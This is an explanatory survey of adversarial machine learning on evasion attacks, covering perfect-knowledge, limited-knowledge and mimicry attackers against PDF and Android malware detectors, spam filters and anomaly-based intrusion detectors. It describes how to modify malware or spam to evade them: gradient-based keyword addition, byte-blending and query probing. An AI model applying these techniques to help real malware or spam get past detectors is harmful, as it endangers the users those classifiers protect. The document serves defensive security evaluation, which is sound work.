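# Perfect-knowledge, limited-knowledge and mimicry attackers in the evaluation of learned classifiers

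## Evasion attacks and what an attacker may know

Email providers, app stores and antivirus companies use learned classifiers to screen what reaches their users. A training algorithm builds such a classifier from thousands of files or messages, each labelled malicious or benign, so that it can sort new ones. People who send spam or write malware want to get past these classifiers, and they control what they send. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that the trained classifier labels it benign, without changing the classifier itself. Research on such attacks belongs to adversarial machine learning, a field that *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces back to work on spam filters in 2004.

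To test how well a classifier resists evasion, an evaluator has to simulate an attacker and decide what that attacker wants, knows and can change. These assumptions are the threat model. The examples throughout are a malicious PDF file and a malicious Android app. Both problems are current. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu and Peng, 2025) describes malicious PDFs as a persistent threat and learned PDF classifiers as often susceptible to attack, and new studies of Android evasion were still appearing in 2026.

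### From a file to a verdict

A classifier computes on numbers, so software must first turn each file into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A PDF consists of linked objects such as pages, images and scripts, and keywords in the file mark what each object is. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used a detector that counts these keywords. Their data yielded about 100 keywords, so each PDF's feature vector contained about 100 counts.

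An Android app is packaged as an apk, a zipped archive containing a manifest, which lists the app's components and the permissions it requests, and a file of compiled code. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, studied Drebin, a detector that examines both parts without running the app. Drebin searches for strings such as a permission to send text messages, a call that reads the phone's identifier, or a network address. It represents the app as a vector with one position for each string, set to 1 if the app contains the string and 0 otherwise. The search produced more than a million features, and the researchers kept the 10,000 most informative.

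Drebin then applies a linear classifier, which computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b

where x is the feature vector, w holds one weight for each feature, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Training sets w and b; Drebin uses a support vector machine (SVM), a method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. A positive weight pushes the score towards "malware" and a negative weight pushes it towards "benign". The verdict comes from a threshold: Drebin labels an app malware if f(x) ≥ 0.

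Suppose the text-message permission has a weight of 1.2, the call for the phone's identifier has a weight of 0.8, and b is −0.5. An app with both features scores 1.5, so the classifier labels it malware. If its author adds two harmless declarations with weights of −0.9 and −0.7, the score falls to −0.1 and the classifier labels the app benign, although the app can still do everything it did before. Neural networks and SVMs with curved boundaries use a more complicated function to compute the score, but they also compare it with a threshold.

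### Detection rate and false positive rate

The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a classifier that flagged every input would have a perfect detection rate but be useless. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate.

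Evaluators deal with this by fixing the false positive rate. They score a set of benign files, set the threshold so that, say, 1% of them are flagged as malware, and then measure how much malware the classifier catches. Demontis and colleagues reported detection at a 1% false positive rate, and the PDF study used 0.5%. Even a 1% rate produces many false alarms when most inputs are benign. The Drebin collection holds 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. At that rate, a detector that caught 96% of the malware in such a collection would raise about 5,390 correct alarms and 1,213 false ones, so almost one alarm in five would be wrong. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that someone whose spam filter blocks many legitimate messages is likely to switch it off, and will then see all the spam.

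### Why a good test score can mislead

Developers normally test a classifier on held-out data, which they collected along with the training data but did not train on. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) identifies the assumption behind this practice as stationarity, meaning that inputs in operation will follow the same distribution as the collected data. An attacker breaks that assumption by deliberately changing inputs in whichever direction hurts the classifier most, and the held-out set contains none of those changed inputs.

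In the Android study, the best classifier detected more than 96% of malware in unmodified apps at a 1% false positive rate, and standard Drebin did almost as well. When a simulated attacker who knew everything about Drebin could change two of the 10,000 features, Drebin's detection rate dropped to 60%.

Malware collected in the wild provides similar but less direct evidence. *EMBER2024* (2025) introduced a benchmark of more than 3.2 million files in six formats, with a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that at first evaded every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many scanners. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the benchmark's own model detects 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate on the ordinary test set, and substantially less on the challenge set. This drop measures how hard the files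 are to detect in general, not what a determined attacker could do to the model, because nobody wrote them to evade this particular model.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli conclude that evaluators need to do a what-if analysis before deployment, simulating the attacks a classifier might face and measuring the damage.

### Evasion and the modification budget

An evasion attack happens after training is finished, whereas in poisoning the attacker tampers with the training data. In older papers, such as those using the taxonomy that Huang and colleagues use, evasion is called an "exploratory integrity attack", exploratory because it leaves training untouched and integrity because something harmful gets past the classifier. Work on image recognition usually uses the term "adversarial examples". For malware, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) states the extra condition that the changed file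 must still do its harm, so a PDF whose exploit no longer works does not count as a successful evasion.

Evaluators set a modification budget, the largest change they allow, because an attacker with no limit could trivially evade detection by swapping the malicious file for a benign one. In the PDF study, the budget ranged from 0 to 50 added keywords. In the Android study, it was the number of features the attacker could change. The budget stands in for the attacker's effort or what the attacker loses by making changes. A spammer, for example, can alter only so many words before the message stops making sense.

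Running the test at every budget gives a curve that starts at the ordinary held-out result, where the budget is zero, and shows how fast detection falls as the budget grows. The linear SVM in the PDF study fell quickly, and adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to evade it. Biggio and Roli use two hypothetical classifiers to show why the whole curve matters. One is more accurate on unmodified inputs but deteriorates faster under attack, so a designer who looked only at the starting point would pick the less robust one.

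An attacker with budget left after crossing the threshold has reason to keep going. The PDF study notes that a defender can easily stop a sample that only just crosses by shifting the threshold slightly, so the study's simulated attacker pushes the score as low as the budget permits.

### Feature space and problem space

So far an attack has meant changing numbers in a vector, but real attackers have to deliver a file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the difference. A feature mapping φ takes each object z in the problem space, such as a PDF or an app, to its vector x = φ(z) in the feature space. A feature-space attack finds a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ benign, while a problem-space attack has to produce a working file z′ that the classifier labels benign.

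Converting the vector back to a file is the hard part because, for software, φ usually has no inverse. Many programs share one vector, and some vectors match no program. Keyword counts in a PDF are a fairly easy case. Adding an object raises a count, but removing one risks corrupting the file, so the PDF study let its attacker only increase counts. Apps are harder because adding one call may also require adding parameters and supporting code, which bring features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η. The finished app's vector is x + δ + η, and η can raise or lower the score.

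They also list the constraints on a realistic attack. The attacker can use only the transformations available to them, and the altered file must keep its required behaviour, look plausible to a human who inspects it, and survive automatic clean-up before classification. A successful feature-space attack is necessary for a problem-space attack but does not guarantee one.

The distinction affects how far one can trust a budget that counts changed features. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both Drebin and a hardened version that forces an attacker to change more features. Against both versions, they produced an evasive variant of every malicious app their tools could process without errors, and most modifications took under 100 seconds. The hardened version looked much safer by a count of changed features, but this attacker could make the extra changes with little effort.

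*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined earlier Android attacks, including the one above with the perfect success rate, and found that many of the modified apps failed to build or no longer behaved as intended. Earlier studies had mostly checked only whether an app would install and start, so their reported success rates are probably too high. *DroidBreaker*'s own method still achieved high evasion rates under stricter tests that compare an app's behaviour before and after modification, which shows that problem-space evasion is practical.

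### What an attacker could know

Biggio, Fumera and Roli break the attacker's knowledge into five items:

- the training data, meaning the actual PDFs or apps and their labels;
- the features, such as which keywords the detector counts or which strings it looks for;
- the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function, for instance a linear SVM;
- the trained parameters, which for a linear classifier are w and b;
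- the classifier's answers to queries, meaning the labels or scores it returns for inputs the attacker submits.

Some of these items are more useful than others. An attacker who knows w, b and the features can compute the score of any candidate file without querying the target, and can see which change lowers it most. An attacker who knows only the features has to estimate how much each one affects the score. A common way to do this is to collect similar files, called surrogate data, and train a surrogate classifier on them. An attacker who can query the target can use its outputs to label the surrogate data. The items also overlap, since someone with the training data, the features and the algorithm can rerun the training and come close to the parameters.

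The list of what an attacker may know has changed little since then. *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025) lists features, model type, weights and dataset, but not queries. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) includes queries, the kind of answer they return, and any randomness that a defence uses when it classifies an input.

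### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Most papers sum up these items in a single word. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge or none, except perhaps the ability to send queries. Grey-box covers the range in between. Biggio and Roli match the three names to perfect, limited and zero knowledge, although other authors use "zero knowledge" differently. Put together, the two sources give roughly this picture:

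| Item | White-box | Grey-box, typical case | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Known | Unknown, but the attacker has similar data | Unknown |
| Features | Known | Known | Unknown or guessed |
| Learning algorithm | Known | Often known | Unknown |
| Trained parameters | Known | Usually unknown | Unknown |
| Query answers | Not needed | Sometimes available | Often available |

Authors do not stick to the definitions in these columns. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a "black-box" adversary has access to the target's training procedure and architecture, which NIST would classify as grey-box. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) gives the black-box attacker no prior information. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) uses "white-box" for varying degrees of access to a model's internals. Biggio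 and Roli doubt that any attacker starts with no knowledge. An attacker knows at least what task the classifier performs and must have some idea which changes to an input could affect it. For example, adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that analyzes only a program's behavior as it runs.

The loose vocabulary affects research. *SoK* (Suya and Hong, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, found that papers using the "black box" label made different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Sorting the attacks by threat model revealed stronger baselines that challenged earlier claims to the best result. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) recommends that authors who write "black box" state exactly how much access they allow.

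### Three attackers and one question

A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Evaluators often justify testing this worst case by Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained parameters nor the training data, and so develops the attack on a surrogate classifier.

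A mimicry attacker makes a malicious input resemble benign ones without using the target's decision function. The attacker's assumed knowledge varies between papers. *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017) describes mimicry as placing a benign file's content inside a malicious PDF, with no specific knowledge of the detector. Demontis and colleagues give their mimicry attacker the feature set and a collection of sample apps.

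A classifier's measured detection rate can depend on the attacker the evaluator assumes. Perfect-knowledge, limited-knowledge and mimicry attacks on the same PDF detector could produce three different rates, even with the same files and the same budget.

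## Mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors and the first attacker taxonomies, 2002 to 2011

The term "mimicry attack" comes from research on intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer or network for signs of a break-in. Some of these systems look for traces of known attacks. Others, called anomaly detectors, build a profile of normal activity from examples recorded while nobody was attacking, and raise an alarm when something does not fit it. To evade an anomaly detector, an attacker has to make the attack fit that profile.

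### The first mimicry attack

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied anomaly detectors that monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. During training, the detector stores every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes in ordinary use. In operation, it counts the runs that are missing from this database. Most attacks make a program issue calls in an order it never normally uses, so the count rises quickly.

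The name "mimicry" continues the biological analogy behind these detectors, which researchers had modelled on the immune system. Wagner and Soto described a successful mimic as one that the immune system accepts as "self". Their attacker takes over a program and then issues a harmful sequence of calls made up entirely of runs the detector has already stored.

Let A be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when A ∩ M is not empty. M is usually large, because an attacker can pad a sequence with calls that have no effect, and almost any system call can serve as padding. A finite-state machine can represent each set, so a program can quickly compute the overlap and either find an attack sequence or show that none exists.

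Wagner and Soto tried this on pH, the only such detector whose source code they could obtain. They trained it over two days on a file transfer server handling hundreds of large downloads, and checked that it detected a published exploit for that server. The first search found nothing, because the exploit relied on three calls that could not be reached without a mismatch against the normal database. They then rewrote the exploit to do similar damage without those calls, and the search found a sequence with no mismatches. It contained more than 130 calls, only eight of which carried out the attack. A stricter alarm threshold would not have detected the sequence, because there were no mismatches to count.

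The paper acknowledges that its test was limited. The researchers checked the sequence offline, using a related and slightly stricter program, and never ran it against a machine running pH. They also used only one exploit, one server program and one detector, which is enough to show that a risk exists but not how large it is.

In this first mimicry attack, Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows the detector's algorithm, because the source code of any popular detector will eventually leak. They also assumed knowledge of most or all of the database of normal behaviour. The same software, configured the same way, behaves much alike on different machines, so an attacker could examine several similar machines and keep only the sequences they have in common. An incomplete copy of the database is enough, because the attacker needs only some sequences that are certain to pass. Wagner and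 Soto did not measure how well an attacker could guess the database this way. Their own search used pH's actual database, which makes the experiment a perfect-knowledge test.

Later malware research used "mimicry" in a weaker sense that no longer included knowledge of the target's decision function. In 2011, Huang and colleagues still listed mimicry among attacks that use both the training data and information about the classifier. In 2013, mimicry became an optional term in an attack objective, and the 2017 Android malware study treated it as a separate level of knowledge. The 2002 result is therefore not evidence about what a poorly informed attacker can do.

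### Blending into network traffic

In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), Fogla, Sharif and colleagues applied the same idea to network traffic and called their method a subclass of mimicry. They targeted PAYL, an anomaly detector that records how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of each length. PAYL scores a new packet by how far its byte frequencies differ from the normal profile for its length, allowing for how much each frequency normally varies. A second version counts pairs of adjacent bytes.

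The attacker in this study knows that the target network uses PAYL and how PAYL learns, but does not have the trained profile or the exact threshold. The attacker controls a machine on another network that already communicates with the target, and builds a substitute profile by watching the normal traffic between the two and applying PAYL's own training method. The attacker then estimates the threshold from the rate of false alarms that an operator would probably accept. Although the study does not use the term, this is a limited-knowledge attacker, and the substitute profile serves as a surrogate classifier. Fogla and colleagues nevertheless write, when they discuss defences, that the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector's model.

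The attacker needed very little data to learn the profile. The researchers collected about 15 days of web traffic to their university department. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, which held more than 4.3 million packets, and gave the attacker the last day. The attacker's single-byte profile settled after 8 to 14 packets, depending on packet length, and the byte-pair profile after 18 to 40. The attacker's profile did not have to match PAYL's exactly, because PAYL has to tolerate some variation in normal traffic. In principle, one normal packet would be enough if PAYL accepted that packet and the attacker could match its statistics perfectly.

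The attacker disguises the attack code by replacing its bytes with bytes common in normal traffic and then adding padding until the byte frequencies match. If the most over-represented byte is δ times as frequent in the substituted code as in normal traffic, an exact match requires a total length of δ times the original. Splitting the attack over several packets leaves more room for padding in each.

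As a baseline, the researchers used an existing tool that varies attack code and pads it to look more normal. PAYL caught every variant at some threshold settings. The blended attacks evaded PAYL at far stricter settings. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal packets, an attack spread over three packets of 1,460 bytes evaded both versions of PAYL. Even at a 10% false positive rate, which would produce more alarms than an operator could handle, five packets of 730 bytes were enough. Short packets were harder to disguise. At 418 bytes and a 10% rate, one of the two substitution methods failed against each version. Counting byte pairs helped the defender only slightly, because normal traffic also varies more on that measure, so the threshold has to be higher.

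These results come from one exploit and one department's traffic, and the attacker's sample came from the same network as PAYL's training data. Someone who already controls a well-placed machine could realistically get such a sample, but the results probably overstate what an outsider could do. As a possible defence, Fogla and colleagues suggested a detector that counts pairs of bytes a certain distance apart, with the distance chosen at random during training and kept secret, somewhat like a cryptographic key. They reported only preliminary results on this detector's accuracy.

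### A game in which both sides know the rules

Machine learning researchers had meanwhile begun to treat evasion as a mathematical problem, using spam filters as their example. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described it as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and payoffs. The classifier was naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam filtering, which adds up the evidence from each word as though the words were independent. A word's contribution is

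log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

and the filter blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. An adversary who knows these values can look for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. If those changes cost more than getting the message through is worth, the adversary leaves it alone. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, but the paper gives an algorithm that approximates it to any desired precision.

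Dalvi and colleagues assume complete information, meaning that both players know all the costs and payoffs and the adversary knows the trained filter. The one exception is that the adversary believes the filter's designer has not anticipated an attack. The designer exploits this by working out what the adversary would do to each possible spam message. When a message x′ arrives, the improved filter estimates its probability under spam as the sum of P(x | spam) over every original message x that the adversary would have turned into x′.

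The paper also proves that an equilibrium always exists if each possible change from one message to another either costs one unit or is impossible. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching strategies alone. Finding one takes time polynomial in the number of possible messages. The result has little direct use in practice because the number of possible messages grows exponentially with the vocabulary, and the calculation needs the exact probability of each message, which neither side has. The paper leaves the general case open.

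They tested the filters on a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, letting the adversary add up to 20 words or replace up to 20 with synonyms. With the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

| Attack | Standard filter | Filter that anticipates the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | Not reported |
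| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The standard filter wrongly blocked two legitimate messages. The improved filter wrongly blocked none in the word-adding test and one in the synonym test, so it improved detection without increasing false alarms.

The drop from 481 missed messages to 93 depended on the improved filter having exact information about the adversary's costs and method, while the adversary was still attacking the old filter. Dalvi and colleagues also ran a repeated version, in which the adversary trained a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's verdicts before each round, an early use of a surrogate classifier. In the word-adding game, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values. Words that spammers added stopped looking legitimate, so spammers dropped them, and the words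 then looked legitimate again.

### Learning about a filter by querying it

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could find out by experiment. Their attacker knows a spam filter's features but not its weights. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit others to see the verdict. A cost function measures how far a message departs from the attacker's ideal spam, for example by counting the words added or removed. The attacker tries to find an accepted message whose cost is close to the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

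For linear classifiers with continuous features, an attacker can provably get as close to the minimum cost as desired. The attacker finds one feature that affects the classification, then measures the weights of the others relative to it by searching for the points where the classification changes. The attacker then changes only the feature with the largest effect relative to its cost.

Reconstructing the filter is harder when features can only be present or absent, as in most spam filters. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so in general the attacker cannot expect to succeed. Lowd and Meek proved that, if all changes have equal cost, the attacker can still find an accepted message that differs from the ideal spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from a message the filter already accepts and moves back towards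 the ideal spam. It undoes one change at a time, or replaces two changes with one, and keeps each step that the filter still accepts. When no such step is left, the message is within the twofold bound.

In practice the attack came closer to the optimum than the theorem guarantees. The researchers trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with thresholds that blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The attacker could change only words from easily guessed lists. The median cost was 11% to 17% above the minimum, and the worst was 50% above. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other in which the attacker never found a feature that changed the classification.

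An attacker who did not know the filter's weights had to send it queries instead. Against the naive Bayes filter, the median number of queries was 261,000 with a 23,000-word dictionary and 25,000 with the thousand most common words. Each query is an email sent to a test account, and a provider could plausibly notice or limit that much traffic. However, Lowd and Meek had designed their algorithm to be easy to analyze, and they pointed out that an attacker who knew about spam would need far fewer queries. Huang and colleagues added that real attackers do not need a near-optimal message and can stop at the first acceptable one. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack slower and easier to notice, but an attacker with enough queries can do nearly as well as one who knows the weights.

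### A taxonomy of attacks

By 2006 the field had attacks on several kinds of detector but no common vocabulary for comparing them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed classifying attacks along three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack, such as poisoning, alters the training data, while an exploratory attack probes or analyses the finished classifier.
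- Security violation: an integrity attack gets something harmful accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set, while an indiscriminate attacker is satisfied with any success of a general kind.

In 2011, Huang and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, added privacy violations to the second axis, meaning attacks that extract confidential information from the learner. Mimicry against pH and blending against PAYL are exploratory integrity attacks. A spammer's attack of adding innocent words by guesswork falls in the same class, because none of the three axes covers what the attacker knows.

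Both papers treated the attacker's knowledge separately. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the learning algorithm is common knowledge, as is usual in security, and doubted that keeping the training data secret helps much against an attacker who already understands the problem. They thought secret features might be realistic for a system with few deployments.

### What a defender can keep secret

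In a discussion of attacks on training data, Huang and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs's principle but warn that assuming an attacker knows everything may be too pessimistic. They say evaluators should work out what a realistic attacker could know and measure how much difference that knowledge makes.

They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Random choices made during training could in theory serve as a secret, but the authors knew of no strong guarantee that this provides, and different random starts may lead to the same classifier. Features are somewhat easier to hide if the designer built them for one particular task. But many tasks use standard features, such as the individual words of a document, and an attacker may be able to approximate specialised features with simpler ones.

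Training data is what a defender can most plausibly keep secret, because organisations often protect their users' data for other reasons. Even so, a spammer can send messages to the filter and so know some of the data it will learn from, an insider may see more, and almost anyone can estimate which words are common in email.

In one case study, Huang and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of information. The target was a detector of unusual traffic volumes on a backbone network, and the attackers added spurious traffic during training so that the detector would later miss a denial-of-service attack. One attacker knew nothing about the traffic, another could see the current volume on the link where the extra traffic entered, and a third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The second attacker increased the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28% by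 raising average link traffic by 10%. No real attacker could have the third one's information, but they included that case to find the limits of the method.

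## Perfect and limited knowledge are defined, 2013 to 2014

By 2011, researchers had simulated attacks on intrusion detectors and spam filters under many assumptions, usually with a method devised for the particular case. Biggio, Fumera and Roli set out a general procedure that the designer of any classifier could follow. Their paper was available as a preprint in 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2014. Also in 2013, a larger group including Biggio and Roli used the procedure to define perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge attackers and compare them on a PDF malware detector.

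### A procedure for simulating attackers

The procedure aims to find weaknesses before deployment. Biggio and Roli use image spam to illustrate the alternative, in which designers respond to each attack only after it has succeeded. In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with signatures of known images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and designers turned to classifiers trained on visual features.

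Biggio, Fumera and Roli want designers to simulate these rounds in advance. They expect this to slow the arms race rather than end it, because attackers will need more time and skill to find the remaining weaknesses.

Their model of the attacker has four parts:

- Goal: what the attacker wants, written as a function to maximise, such as the share of spam that the filter accepts.
- Knowledge: which of the five items of knowledge the attacker has, numbered k.i (training data), k.ii (features), k.iii (learning algorithm), k.iv (trained parameters) and k.v (query answers).
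- Capability: whether the attacker can alter training data, test data or both, how many samples of each class, and which features of each sample by how much.
- Strategy: the changes that best achieve the goal, given the attacker's knowledge and capability.

According to the paper, earlier work had discussed the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively. The numbered items let an evaluator state exactly what a simulated attacker knows. The evaluator then works out the attacker's best strategy, applies it to the malicious test samples and measures the classifier's performance in the usual way. Repeating the test with one assumption changed shows how much that assumption matters.

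One of the paper's three applications is a spam filter. The researchers trained two kinds of linear classifier, an SVM and logistic regression, on 10,000 emails from a public collection and tested them on the next 10,000. They trained each kind with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words as features, for eight filters in total. The simulated attacker had perfect knowledge. It knew the features, the kind of decision function, and every weight and threshold, so access to the training data or to query answers would have added nothing.

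The attacker could change up to n_max words in a spam message, either by adding words or by disguising words already in it, for instance by misspelling them. The best strategy against a linear filter is to go through all words in decreasing order of absolute weight. The attacker adds each missing word that counts towards "legitimate" and disguises each word present that counts towards "spam", until reaching the limit of n_max changes.

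All eight filters performed about equally well on unmodified mail. Under attack, every filter let through all the test spam after 30 to 50 changed words, even at a false positive rate of 10%. But their performance declined at very different speeds, and logistic regression with 20,000 words held up best for every number of changed words allowed.

In another application, the attacker knew much less. An impostor tried to get past a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint, knowing whom to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but nothing about its decision function. At a threshold that normally lets in one impostor in 1,000, the system accepted 10% of those who presented a perfect copy of the client's face and about 70% of those who presented a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The authors concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. Still, an attacker who can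 copy a legitimate input closely enough has little need to know how the classifier works, and mimicry attacks on malware detectors rely on the same idea.

The paper lists two limits of its approach. The results depend on the data the evaluator has. Because the approach is meant for any application, it offers only general guidance on simulating an attack in a particular one.

### The two attackers

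The PDF study grew out of a disagreement about whether nonlinear classifiers, which have curved decision boundaries, might resist evasion. Attacks on linear classifiers were already well understood by 2013. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov built a PDF malware detector that year and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files when the detector used an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which draws a curved boundary by comparing each input with stored training examples. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the boundary was too complicated for an attacker to reverse-engineer.

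Biggio and Roli considered the attack suitable for linear classifiers but too simple to reveal anything about nonlinear ones. An attacker who knows the classifier can compute the gradient of its score, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature, even when the boundary is curved. Biggio and colleagues, joined by Šrndić and Laskov, tested this idea and presented the result at a European machine learning conference in 2013.

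In the paper, the perfect-knowledge (PK) attacker knows the feature space, the type of classifier and the trained model. The limited-knowledge (LK) attacker knows only the feature space and the type of classifier. This attacker collects a surrogate dataset from the same underlying distribution as the training data and trains a surrogate classifier on it. The data could come, for example, from recording network traffic or gathering emails from another source.

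When the LK attacker can query the target, it trains its surrogate on the labels the target returns instead of the true ones. The surrogate has to imitate the target, so it should learn the target's mistakes too.

Both attackers have the same goal and the same modification budget, so any difference in their success comes from knowledge. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) restated the definitions with the numbered items. The PK attacker has k.ii, k.iii and k.iv, and does not need k.v. The LK attacker has k.ii and k.iii, and may also have k.v. Neither has the training data, k.i.

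Later papers changed these definitions slightly. In 2017, Biggio and Roli added the training data to what a perfect-knowledge attacker knows. They also split limited knowledge into attacks with surrogate data, where the attacker knows the type of learning algorithm, and attacks with surrogate learners, where the attacker does not. The LK attacker of 2013 fits the surrogate-data case and is fairly well informed, because it already knows which features the classifier uses. Someone who knew only that a mail server scans PDFs for malware would first have to find out which features the scanner uses.

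### The attack objective

Let x⁰ be the feature vector of the original malicious file and x the vector of a modified version. The paper writes the classifier's score as g(x), with the threshold at zero. The attacker solves this problem:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d measures the distance between the two vectors, and d_max is the modification budget. An LK attacker cannot compute g(x), so it minimises the surrogate's score, ĝ(x), instead.

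The attack searches for the minimum by gradient descent. Starting at x⁰, it computes the gradient and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the step exceeds the budget, the algorithm moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this until a further step makes almost no difference. PDF keyword counts can only be whole numbers, so for PDFs the algorithm picks the single permitted change that best matches the gradient's direction and lowers the objective.

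This works well if the score decreases all the way from the malicious file to the benign region, but for many nonlinear classifiers it does not. Training fits the score to the training examples, and almost nothing determines its value in parts of the feature space that contain none. Gradient descent can enter such a low-density region and fail in two ways. The score may be flat there but still on the malicious side, so the search stops without evading the classifier. Or the surrogate may give the point a benign score while the real target gives it a malicious one. An LK attacker with little data is more likely to fail in the second way, because a small sample leaves more of the space empty.

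Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known benign samples:

minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The sum runs over n samples xᵢ that the classifier labels benign. The kernel k is a function that is largest when x equals xᵢ and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. In the experiments it was exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h), where the bandwidth h sets how quickly the value shrinks. With h = 10, the value used for PDFs, a benign file that differs from x by 5 keywords contributes about 0.61 to the sum, and one that differs by 50 contributes less than 0.01. The average of these contributions estimates the density of benign files around x. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much this density counts against the score, and λ = 0 gives the plain attack.

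Biggio and colleagues called the addition the mimicry component because its effect resembles that of mimicry attacks on network intrusion detectors. It pulls the search towards areas full of benign files, where the surrogate's estimate is more reliable and the score tends to be low. The route is less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score. In their 2014 chapter, they add that the term can also steer the search away from low-density points that would evade the classifier, which hinders the attack most when few changes are allowed.

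### Turning a 3 into a 7

The researchers trained a linear SVM on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell 3s from 7s, then modified a 3 until the classifier labelled it a 7. Each image had 784 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255. The attacker had perfect knowledge and could change the grey levels by a total of 5,000, equivalent to turning about 20 pixels from black to white. The attack ran for 500 steps, each using 10 of that total.

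With λ = 0, the score fell quickly and the classifier mislabelled the image, but the result hardly looked like a 7. The attack had only made the image unlike the 3s the classifier was trained on. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a blend of a 3 and a 7.

The plain attack was the better choice here because it fooled this classifier with less effort. Whether the term helps depends partly on the shape of the boundary. If the classifier encloses the malicious class and treats everything outside as benign, the attacker only has to move away from known malware. If it encloses the benign class, the attacker has to get inside that region, and a search that moves toward the benign samples is more likely to succeed.

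### The PDF experiment

The main experiment used 500 malicious PDFs from the public Contagio collection and 500 benign ones from the web. The researchers split these at random into 500 files for training and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over five splits. The features were the detector's roughly 100 keyword counts, each capped at 100 so that a few extreme files would not dominate.

Because the attacker could only add keywords, the objective had the extra constraint x⁰ ≤ x. The distance d was the number of keywords added, up to 50. For each budget, the researchers reported the false negative rate (the share of malicious files the classifier missed) at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

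The LK attacker trained each surrogate on 100 files labeled by the target, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. The researchers trained five surrogates for each split and averaged the results. True labels gave similar results because the targets classified almost all of the test files correctly, so the LK attacker hardly needed access to the target in this experiment.

Without the mimicry term, the PK attacker needed only 5 to 10 added keywords to evade the linear SVM almost every time. Changing the SVM's regularization parameter, which sets how heavily training penalises errors, made no difference. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the same keyword until its count reached the cap, then moved to the next. In most cases the keyword was /Linearized, which is common in legitimate PDFs and rare in malicious ones.

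The SVM with an RBF kernel was harder to evade than the linear one, but evasion also succeeded against it as the attacker was allowed more changes. Its curved boundary did not protect the detector against an attack designed for it, contrary to what Šrndić and Laskov had suspected.

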